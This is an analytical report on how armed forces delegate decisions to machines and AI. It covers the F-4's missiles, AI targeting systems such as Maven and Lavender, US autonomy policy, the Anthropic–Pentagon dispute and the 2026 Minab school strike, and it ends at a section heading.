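Combat also showed that the design didn't suit the fighting. The fighter's computer was designed for attacking a large bomber flying high and straight. Readying and launching a Sparrow took about 5.2 seconds, which is a long time when the target is turning. The crew also had to look down at their instruments when they needed to look out of the cockpit.

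Training was also poor. The Navy was using its fighter squadrons to bomb ground targets, which left less time to practise air combat, and it gave them too few missiles and realistic targets for training. It responded in 1969 by opening the Navy Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, at Miramar in California. According to HistoryNet, the school began as a department of the F-4 training squadron. Its instructors flew aircraft that behaved like the enemy's, so students could practise against aircraft other than the F-4.

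### The gun or the training?

Many pilots blamed the F-4's lack of a built-in gun. A missile needs some distance to arm and steer, so a pilot who got very close behind a MiG had no weapon he could use. The Air Force agreed, and in 1967 it hung guns in pods under some of its F-4s and began to receive the F-4E, which had a built-in gun and reached Southeast Asia in late 1968. The Navy never put a built-in gun in its F-4s and relied on better training and better missiles.

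When heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy shot down about twelve MiGs for each aircraft it lost to them, while the Air Force's ratio stayed at around two to one. Over the whole war, Air Force F-4s scored only about one in seven of their victories with guns. The Navy's older F-8 Crusader had guns, and its pilots had trained for close combat. It had the best kill ratio of any American fighter in the war, but it scored most of its kills with Sidewinder missiles.

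This is fairly good evidence that training mattered more than the gun, but it has weaknesses. The Navy was also using improved Sidewinders and had improved its maintenance, and the two services flew in different areas. The Navy lost so few aircraft to MiGs in 1972 that two or three more losses would have roughly halved its kill ratio. Counting gun kills also leaves out the chances that pilots without guns could not take.

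Judging by the Ault figures, unreliable equipment seems to have lowered Sparrow's success rate more than crew error did. If crews had made no mistakes in combat, the rate would have risen from 13 to about 19 per cent (0.34 × 0.75 × 0.74). If the control system and the missile had worked as well as they did when new, with no improvement in the crews, it would have risen to about 27 per cent (0.72 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74). Both estimates treat the stages as independent. They also cover only the shots that crews tried to take, so they leave out the additional good chances that better-trained pilots would have created.

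With both the Pentomic division and the gunless F-4, the force relied on something without proof that it worked in real conditions. That meets the first half of the test for premature delegation, but neither case qualifies, because no machine took over the decision to attack.

### Why forces hurry

The clearest cause in the Army's case is fear of two rivals: the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons, and the US Air Force, which was taking a growing share of the budget. S. L. A. Marshall, a military historian close to the Army, wrote that when an army "looks outdated, its support falls away". The Army's judgement also followed its interests. Bacevich finds its criticism of the Air Force's nuclear strategy careful and wise, but the Army applied almost none of that care to its own nuclear weapons. A foreign threat and civilian pressure helped to produce a bad doctrine in this case, although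 Posen expects them to correct a service's bad habits.

Success can also make a force careless. The Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 because it thought the system had triumphed. Marshall thought something similar had happened after Hiroshima, when soldiers concluded from one spectacular weapon that everything about their profession had changed.

Tight budgets can make a force change too late or too early. They delayed mechanization in Poland and Britain, where the new equipment cost more than the old. They hurried the adoption of the Pentomic division, because nuclear weapons seemed to offer the same fighting power with fewer soldiers. The Navy saved money on the less visible parts of its missiles, and Ault's team found that a lack of funds had seriously cut back reliability studies for both Sparrow and the F-4's newer control system. The team also doubted that fixed-price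 development contracts saved anything, because it thought the government usually ended up paying the full cost, waiting longer or getting a worse product.

This evidence makes it harder to blame suppliers' claims. Ault's team concluded that the manufacturers delivered about as much quality as the Navy specified and paid for, and that the Navy had set quality goals where it needed requirements. It did not accuse the manufacturers of deceiving the Navy. A supplier could honestly have quoted the 57 per cent for new missiles, because the Navy's own test centre had produced the figure, but a buyer would have been wrong to expect the same in combat.

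The F-4 and Patriot were both used outside the conditions they were designed for. Safeguard was designed to hit warheads in nearly empty space, and the F-4 to hit bombers that flew straight. In each case the easier problem came first, and a design that suited it was then used in a war with more varied targets. Buyers can easily miss the difference in conditions, because the machine is the same and its test record is real.

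### What peacetime can show

A force at peace has trouble proving that it changed too late or too early. The Pentomic division never fought, so nobody knows how it would have done. The Army introduced its replacement, ROAD, without any field tests, as Davis notes, yet ROAD remained the standard for about twenty years. There is no simple rule about testing, because an untested change can work and a test staged for reporters can make a bad change look good.

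Realistic trials at home can still reveal a lot. Sparrow's success rate fell from 57 per cent for new missiles to 23 per cent in fleet firings in the United States, which is most of the way to the 13 per cent it achieved in combat. The Navy could therefore have discovered most of this decline before the war by firing ordinary missiles from ordinary squadrons' aircraft. Such trials would not have exposed the crews' difficulties, because crews did their part correctly in 96 per cent of firings at home but only 68 per cent in combat.

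## Which decisions have armed forces handed to AI by late 2026?

By December 2026, armed forces were using AI mainly to find and rank targets and to steer weapons in the last moments before impact. In most cases a person still decided whether to attack. The exceptions were defensive systems such as Patriot in automatic mode and a few weapons that choose their own targets, though there is less evidence about those weapons.

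### Six steps of an attack

A force can hand some steps of an attack to a machine and keep others. The steps are finding a possible target, identifying it, choosing it and a weapon to use against it, authorising the attack, guiding the weapon and assessing the damage. "In the loop" describes only authorisation, so a person can be in the loop for every strike even if a machine did all the earlier steps.

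| System | Find and identify | Choose | Authorise | Guide | Assess | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (US) | Machine proposes, people check | Machine ranks, officer picks | Person | Depends on weapon | Machine reads damage reports | US officials |
| Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | Machine proposes, analyst checks | Officer | Person | Depends on weapon | Unclear | Israeli army, unnamed officers |
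| Drones with last-stretch guidance (Ukraine, Russia) | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Machine, near the target | Pilot or a second drone | Makers, soldiers |
| V2U drone (Russia) | Machine | Machine | Person, at launch | Machine | Unclear | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Harpy (Israel) | Machine | Machine | Person, at launch | Machine | Unclear | Maker |
| Patriot, automatic mode (US) | Machine, crew checks if there is time | Machine | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine | Machine and crew | US Army, official inquiries |

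### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is an AI decision-support system, meaning software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to a person. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out possible militant hideouts in drone footage from the Middle East. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the American software company Palantir then expanded it. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with what munition.

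Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets of one kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The White House said on 8 April 2026 that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war. That is about 340 a day. Officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets, but the White House figure covers all strikes, so it does not show how many targets Maven proposed.

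Many officers can check targets at once, so the pace alone does not prove that they were careless. If checking a target took one person half an hour, checking 340 a day would take 170 hours of work, or a full eight-hour shift from about 21 people. The Pentagon could easily have found that many. In the statements Klare quotes, officials do not say how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent or how often they rejected one.

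Those statements are mostly about speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference run by the supplier, Palantir, that commanders could now go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Neither gave an error rate.

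Critics doubt that approval by a person is enough, and witnesses made this point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The most relevant case was the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war, although it is unclear whether AI contributed to it.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

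The Israeli army has used at least two systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender, according to press reports, rates people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or another armed group.

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses Gospel. In November 2023 it said the system helped it produce targets quickly, and that it aimed for the system's recommendations to match analysts' identifications completely. Aviv Kochavi, the army's recently retired head, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021.

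The account of Lavender comes mostly from an April 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. According to them, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

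If the figures of 37,000 and 10 per cent are both right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though nobody has shown how many of them the army attacked. Checking that a target was a man could reveal that the system had confused a fighter with a female relative, but not that it had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter.

The army denied most of this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that striking it complied with the army's rules and international law.

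In both accounts, a person approved each target, so they disagree mainly about how much that person did. The officers described their own work in detail, but they were few, and outsiders cannot question them. The army's reply describes its rules, which don't show what officers did under pressure. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often analysts rejected the system's proposals.

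### Drones that steer themselves

Jamming gave Ukraine and Russia a strong reason to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and the radio link often fails near the target because of jammers or because the drone is flying low. Makers therefore add a small computer that keeps the drone pointed at a target the pilot has marked on the video, even after the link fails. The computer tracks the target by comparing each new image with the previous one.

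The pilot still finds, identifies and chooses the target. But once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack if, for example, a civilian vehicle pulls up beside the target. In that respect the drone is like a homing missile, which armed forces have used for decades.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A force that had needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need fewer than two. These figures do not come from a controlled trial, and the makers benefit if buyers believe them.

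Both armies also keep pilots in control despite jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind it. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it shows that jamming does not always force an army to automate.

There is less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had attacked targets without human help on a small scale, but this is the company's claim about its own product. According to Just Security, Ukrainian military intelligence has reported that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine can learn from wreckage what computer the drone carries, but not how often Russian crews let it choose targets.

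Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from about 1990, flies over an area and dives at any radar whose signal matches its list. A person decides when and where to launch it, and the weapon then selects and attacks the target itself. Harpy's task is much easier than the V2U's because a radar transmits a signal that reveals it and a vehicle does not.

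### Defensive systems

Armed forces have delegated the most to weapons that defend a ship, vehicle or base, where there may be only seconds to react. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on many warships, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without further orders once the crew has set it to automatic. Trophy, an Israeli system fitted to tanks, detects an approaching rocket or missile and fires at it automatically.

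These systems guard a small area, and few friendly objects fly straight at a tank or warship at high speed, so they have fewer chances of a false alarm than Patriot. They still make mistakes. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse missiles. A few rounds hit the Missouri but hurt nobody.

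### China

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no recent combat to study and must rely on official writings, manufacturers' claims and foreign governments' assessments. Chinese military texts call for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions and coordinates forces. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a related concept in which AI would help find weak points in an enemy's forces and direct strikes at them.

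In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy. This is weak evidence of what the Chinese military does, because Esper was a rival's official repeating an advertisement. Reuters reported in 2025 that procurement notices and patents showed Chinese military researchers seeking AI for planning battles and for drones that recognise targets, but it could not establish whether all of these products existed.

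Since 2018, China's diplomats have supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but they defined such weapons to include only those that cannot be stopped once started. China could therefore use drones that choose their own targets without breaking the ban, as long as an operator could recall them.

### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that choose targets. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

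People often misread the directive. Lawfare explains that it does not prohibit any type of weapon and only determines when one needs extra review. An unnamed defence official told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive keeps a human "in the loop", but its rules do not contain that phrase. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that some campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive banned them. The belief that it is a ban could cause doctrinal lag if officers refuse to develop something that the rules allow.

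The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or a specific group that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone that steers itself to a tank its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of a given model in an area is autonomous.

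Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. At the second review, the officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that crews have adequate training and doctrine to understand its limits. These requirements closely match the two parts of the test for premature delegation, and Patriot's training in 2003 would almost certainly have failed the second requirement.

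However, the directive leaves several gaps:

- Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack do not need the senior review, though they still need testing and training. This exemption seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode.
- The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.
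- The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so Maven probably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right.
- Outsiders cannot see how the reviews work in practice. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to identify the weapons under review, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported.

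### Anthropic and the June order

In 2026 the US government set out to adopt AI faster and to stop suppliers from restricting how it used their products. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits barring the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's critical account, *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from military work.

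Claude was already proposing targets within Maven, and the dispute was not about that use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use AI in that way, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions its product could serve. OpenAI, which the Pentagon brought in to replace Anthropic, said its agreement kept people responsible for the use of force.

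Both sides had a reasonable argument. Amodei raised the first part of the test for premature delegation, and a maker may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. But a private company is not accountable to voters for how a country fights, and a force cannot safely depend on software that its maker might withdraw during a war. A contract with one company is also a poor way to settle this question, since the Pentagon can sign with another.

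President Donald Trump sided with the Pentagon. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system they rely on without government approval. It also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though the agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A month earlier the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

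The June order addresses both doctrinal lag and premature delegation. It requires agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires AI to be controllable and robust, and defines robustness as performing well even "outside intended operating conditions", which is where Patriot and the F-4's missiles failed. The timing is a concern, however, because the models were to arrive at once, while officials had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. The Pentagon's budget request would also have cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing by two thirds, according to Liang.

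The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 version seems to be the latest public one. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. The same month, the Senate's armed services committee approved a draft law that would require that operators be able to stop a weapon and would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

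### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own branch.

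The plan still needs a law from Congress. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and 7 January for nominating its commander. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

Hegseth presented the command as a cure for doctrinal lag. He named the project after Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in 1415. English archers had already beaten the French with longbows at Crécy in 1346, so Agincourt is a better example of an army failing to adapt than of a surprise invention. The planned career paths for robotics specialists resemble the ones that helped American naval aviation between the world wars.

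Under the memo, the command's job is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces. This would not by itself hand any decision to a machine, because a person can fly an unmanned aircraft by remote control throughout an attack. But a force that buys very large numbers of drones will struggle to provide a pilot for each, so it will have a strong reason to let them do more by themselves.

### The talks in Geneva

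Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at a UN arms conference in Geneva since 2014. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a separate joint declaration on military AI.

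The Geneva conference works by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. Governments also have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and the definition would largely determine what any international rules could do. China's definition would exclude nearly every weapon now in use. The Pentagon's would include Harpy, the V2U and Patriot's automatic mode. Neither would clearly cover software such as Maven or Lavender, which proposes targets for a person to approve.

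## Was the Minab school strike a failure of delegation?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The preliminary American finding was that US forces hit the school by mistake because their data on the target were out of date. Nobody has shown that a machine decided to fire. The dispute is over why no one caught the outdated data, and whether people had left the checking to software.

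### What is known about the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran, the staff phoned parents to fetch their children, but many pupils were still waiting when the missiles struck, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, collected local accounts of two missiles landing less than a minute apart at about 11:20 a.m., though some accounts mention three. The weapons were Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles that usually fly to coordinates chosen before launch. The preliminary finding is that the error was in the choice of target, not in the missiles'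 guidance.

Reported death tolls run from 156 to about 180. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and thinks the total could be as high as 168. In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave 156, correcting the 168 reported by Iranian state media. In July, Reuters (2026) was still citing Iranian officials' figure of more than 175, and American senators used about the same number. The lower figures are more reliable, because Airwars checked names against independent sources and the prosecutor had no obvious motive to reduce the count.

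The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, NPR reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in late June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might be the cause.

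A general from outside Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly gave it his findings in April. Its commander, Admiral Cooper, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October the partisan site Crust News, summarising a Bloomberg story in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), said Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November elections. No version seems to have been published by early December, so most of what is known about the causes at Minab comes from officials who spoke anonymously. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted it in less than a month.

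### How the old error reached the missiles

Pieced together from those officials and from satellite images, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The building became a school. It had once been part of the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and says a play area is visible from 2017.
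2. The main American intelligence database kept listing the site as military.
3. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and made a note of it. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. An American official told the Associated Press much the same, and added that the people who prepared targets did not know the building was a school.
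4. The list of possible targets grew quickly. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites the Washington Post for the claim that officials added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, with years-old files to review for each target. It is unclear whether the school was among them or had been on an older list.
5. Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, an article for CNN, gives their reason as "expediency", in the words of two sources.
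6. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Anyone can check the first step against satellite images. Several news organisations support the second and third, though they may have spoken to the same officials. Only CNN's sources support the fifth step, which matters most for deciding what kind of failure this was. If it is true, the commanders knew in general terms that their data were out of date and went ahead.

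### Ordinary human error

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports, from its own sources, that the early rush to blame AI was wrong. The best argument for this view is that the same errors could have led to the strike without any AI. People failed to update a database, an analyst's note went to the wrong place, and officers approved a target without looking at a recent picture.

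The same thing happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it on a map. The databases that should have stopped the strike still showed the embassy at its old address. No AI was involved, and the pace was far slower.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a longer series that includes the Kabul strike and the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The argument for blaming the Pentagon is sound because, even if software contributed, people chose to use it, decided how fast to work and approved the strikes.

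But "human error" explains the wrong entry better than it explains the failure to catch it. The analyst's note dates from 2019, so the force had until 2026 to find it, and somebody should have checked the file again in the last few weeks before the strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that information sometimes goes unverified in fast-moving situations, such as the opening days of a war. That is also a human failing, but it depends on speed.

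### A process too fast to check

Just Security reports that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the military could process before it had Maven, its AI decision-support system. If the same number of people had reviewed ten times as many targets, they would have had a tenth of the time for each one, so a half-hour check would have shrunk to three minutes.

Striking more targets adds to the problem even when checks are as good as before. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in every 1,000 entries on an old target list is really a civilian building.

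| Targets struck | Share of wrong entries that reviewers catch | Expected strikes on civilian buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | None | 1 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.5 |

Here, reviewers who catch nine errors in ten only offset a tenfold rise in pace. A force that speeds up has to catch a larger share of its errors to keep the number of mistakes from rising, and speed usually makes checking worse.

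The most specific evidence about software comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but the article summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the unreleased review. The officials reportedly named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file.

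Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command has also tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes are weak evidence of fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as designed, but they suggest that before the strike Maven was not doing a check some of its users were counting on.

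The explanation is incomplete because commanders chose the pace of the strikes. In March 2003 the United States and Britain fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq in a single day after months of planning, without anything like Maven. American officials had also been preparing targets in Iran for several years. If the school was on one of their older target lists, Maven may only have passed along an entry that people had made, and an impatient commander could have approved the same entry from a spreadsheet.

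### Cuts to the people who check

A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the administration's cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create an office for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Hegseth greatly reduced. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, said the cuts stopped its work updating "no-strike lists", which record schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places.

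Erfan, again summarising Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon cut its staff for this work by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

This explanation is appealing because these were the people whose job was to check whether a building was a school. They could probably have told within minutes from a recent satellite image, since by 2018 such images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

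It is less certain that the old team would have asked. Bryant himself says the no-strike lists were well known to be out of date while he was there. The analyst's note had already been lost for about three years when Congress called for the office, and the office did not find it either. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets over an eight-hour shift would also have had less than five minutes for each, and one person would have had 29 seconds. But a full team could have done most of its work in the weeks before the war, when the lists were growing, and its absence probably mattered most then. The cuts removed a good chance of catching the error, though nobody can say exactly how large that chance was.

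The three explanations are compatible. An American official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers. The official was also using the remark to justify the delay in publishing, but it fits the other evidence.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the strike and the part AI played in choosing targets. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), House Democrats wanted to know whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the result. The answers would help, but a bare "yes, a person verified it" would settle little. More useful would be:

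- The date on which the building first became a proposed target. A date before the military used Maven on Iran would mean that people made the original mistake, and software at most repeated it.
- What reviewers saw on the screen. If it showed the age of the intelligence, they ignored a warning. If Maven combined the sources into a clean entry without dates, the software hid the problem.
- The time each reviewer spent on the file, and how many proposed targets reviewers rejected that day compared with earlier campaigns.
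- Whether reviewers elsewhere removed other outdated targets before the war. If they did, checks were still working in some places and somebody skipped this one.
- Whether the school was on any no-strike list, including the versions from before the staff cuts.

Some of this evidence may be harder to find because of how the military handled the aftermath. It normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reports that the first two were finished within a week and pointed to American responsibility. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. That stage had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. CNN's sources said that the military could have done both, and that Central Command had let only a handful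 of officers see what the witnesses said.

### Applying the test

On a strict reading, the Minab strike does not meet the first condition for premature delegation, which is that the force handed a decision to a machine. In a statement reposted by Newswav, Admiral Cooper said during the campaign that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and nothing published about Minab contradicts him. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

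A force that speeds up can lose a check without ever deciding to give it up, and that resembles delegation. Commanders can also drop a check knowingly because they want to strike before the enemy hides or fires, which is different. If CNN's sources are right about the bypassed warnings, the commanders in the Minab strike dropped the check knowingly. That may have been reckless, but no machine took over the checking. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado believed a false alarm, whereas these commanders reportedly overrode a true warning.

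Staff can also skip a check because they assume the software has done it, which is an error of omission. Bloomberg's account of staff who expected Maven to catch stale data fits this pattern. In that case, the users thought the software was responsible for the check, while its maker thought the users were, so nobody did it.

This second kind should count as premature delegation, because the test is who actually makes a decision, whatever the paperwork shows. Staff had handed over a check that the software was not built to do, and a reviewer who sees no warning has no reason to correct anything. If formal approval were enough to clear a force, no use of an AI decision-support system could count as premature delegation, since a person always signs. Witnesses raised this doubt before Congress in September, probably at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial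 Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

A good objection to widening the term in this way is that armies have always skipped checks when they were in a hurry, so the term explains nothing if it covers every rushed decision made where a computer was in use. The wider term could also shift blame from commanders to software, which is Crootof's worry. The charge therefore needs evidence that particular people skipped a particular check because they believed the machine had done it.

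For Minab, that evidence comes only from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed officials on what some staff expected. It is enough to take the possibility seriously but not to establish it. The neglected database and the haste of the opening strikes are better supported as causes. If the published findings confirm Bloomberg's account, Minab would be a case of prematurely delegating the check on a target, but not the decision to fire.

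## How far do the historical cases apply to AI?

People who argue about military AI often compare it to older weapons. Advocates of faster adoption cite the tank or the aircraft carrier and warn that a force that waits will lose. Critics cite Patriot's automatic mode and warn that rushing will lead a force to kill people it never meant to attack. The tank is a fair guide to how quickly a force should buy AI and practise with it, but Patriot is a better guide to which decisions AI should make without a person.

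### The tank and the missile battery

When Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, he cited the longbow at Agincourt to argue for moving quickly. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, had made a more technical case in December 2016, saying that "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" would bring the real gains from AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the retired general Mark Milley wrote in 2024 that America was not ready for the wars of the future. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) reports that Schmidt and others regard AI's present gaps as temporary and expect more data and computing power to close them.

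This argument holds only if AI gives an advantage big enough to decide a campaign, a rival is about to get it, and a latecomer would have too little time to catch up. The historical cases support the third condition only for some countries. The US Army created its Armored Force 17 months before the United States entered the Second World War, and the US Navy rewrote its carrier doctrine in the middle of the war. The United States had an ocean between it and its enemies, and the industry to recover from a slow start. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, too quickly for the French army to change how it used its tanks.

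Even if all of this holds for AI, the comparison does not justify delegating decisions to it. Tank commanders and carrier pilots still chose what to attack, so an army could adopt the tank without handing decisions to a machine. Advocates who also want AI to choose targets or fire weapons need another argument, and they usually appeal to speed.

The comparison with Patriot comes mainly from people who studied the shootdowns. In his preface to *Patriot Wars*, Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous systems, called its lessons "vital for understanding the role of humans and automation in lethal systems". Hawley suspects that promoters of newer automation think, "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments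 rule out autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Both organisations argue mainly from law and ethics, but they share Hawley's worry about machines that behave unexpectedly.

The critics' argument holds only if AI meets situations that its testers did not foresee, fails in ways that the people beside it cannot spot in time, and does more harm through those failures than it prevents. The last premise is the hardest to establish, because Patriot probably saved many lives in the same war in which it killed three airmen.

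### What has not changed

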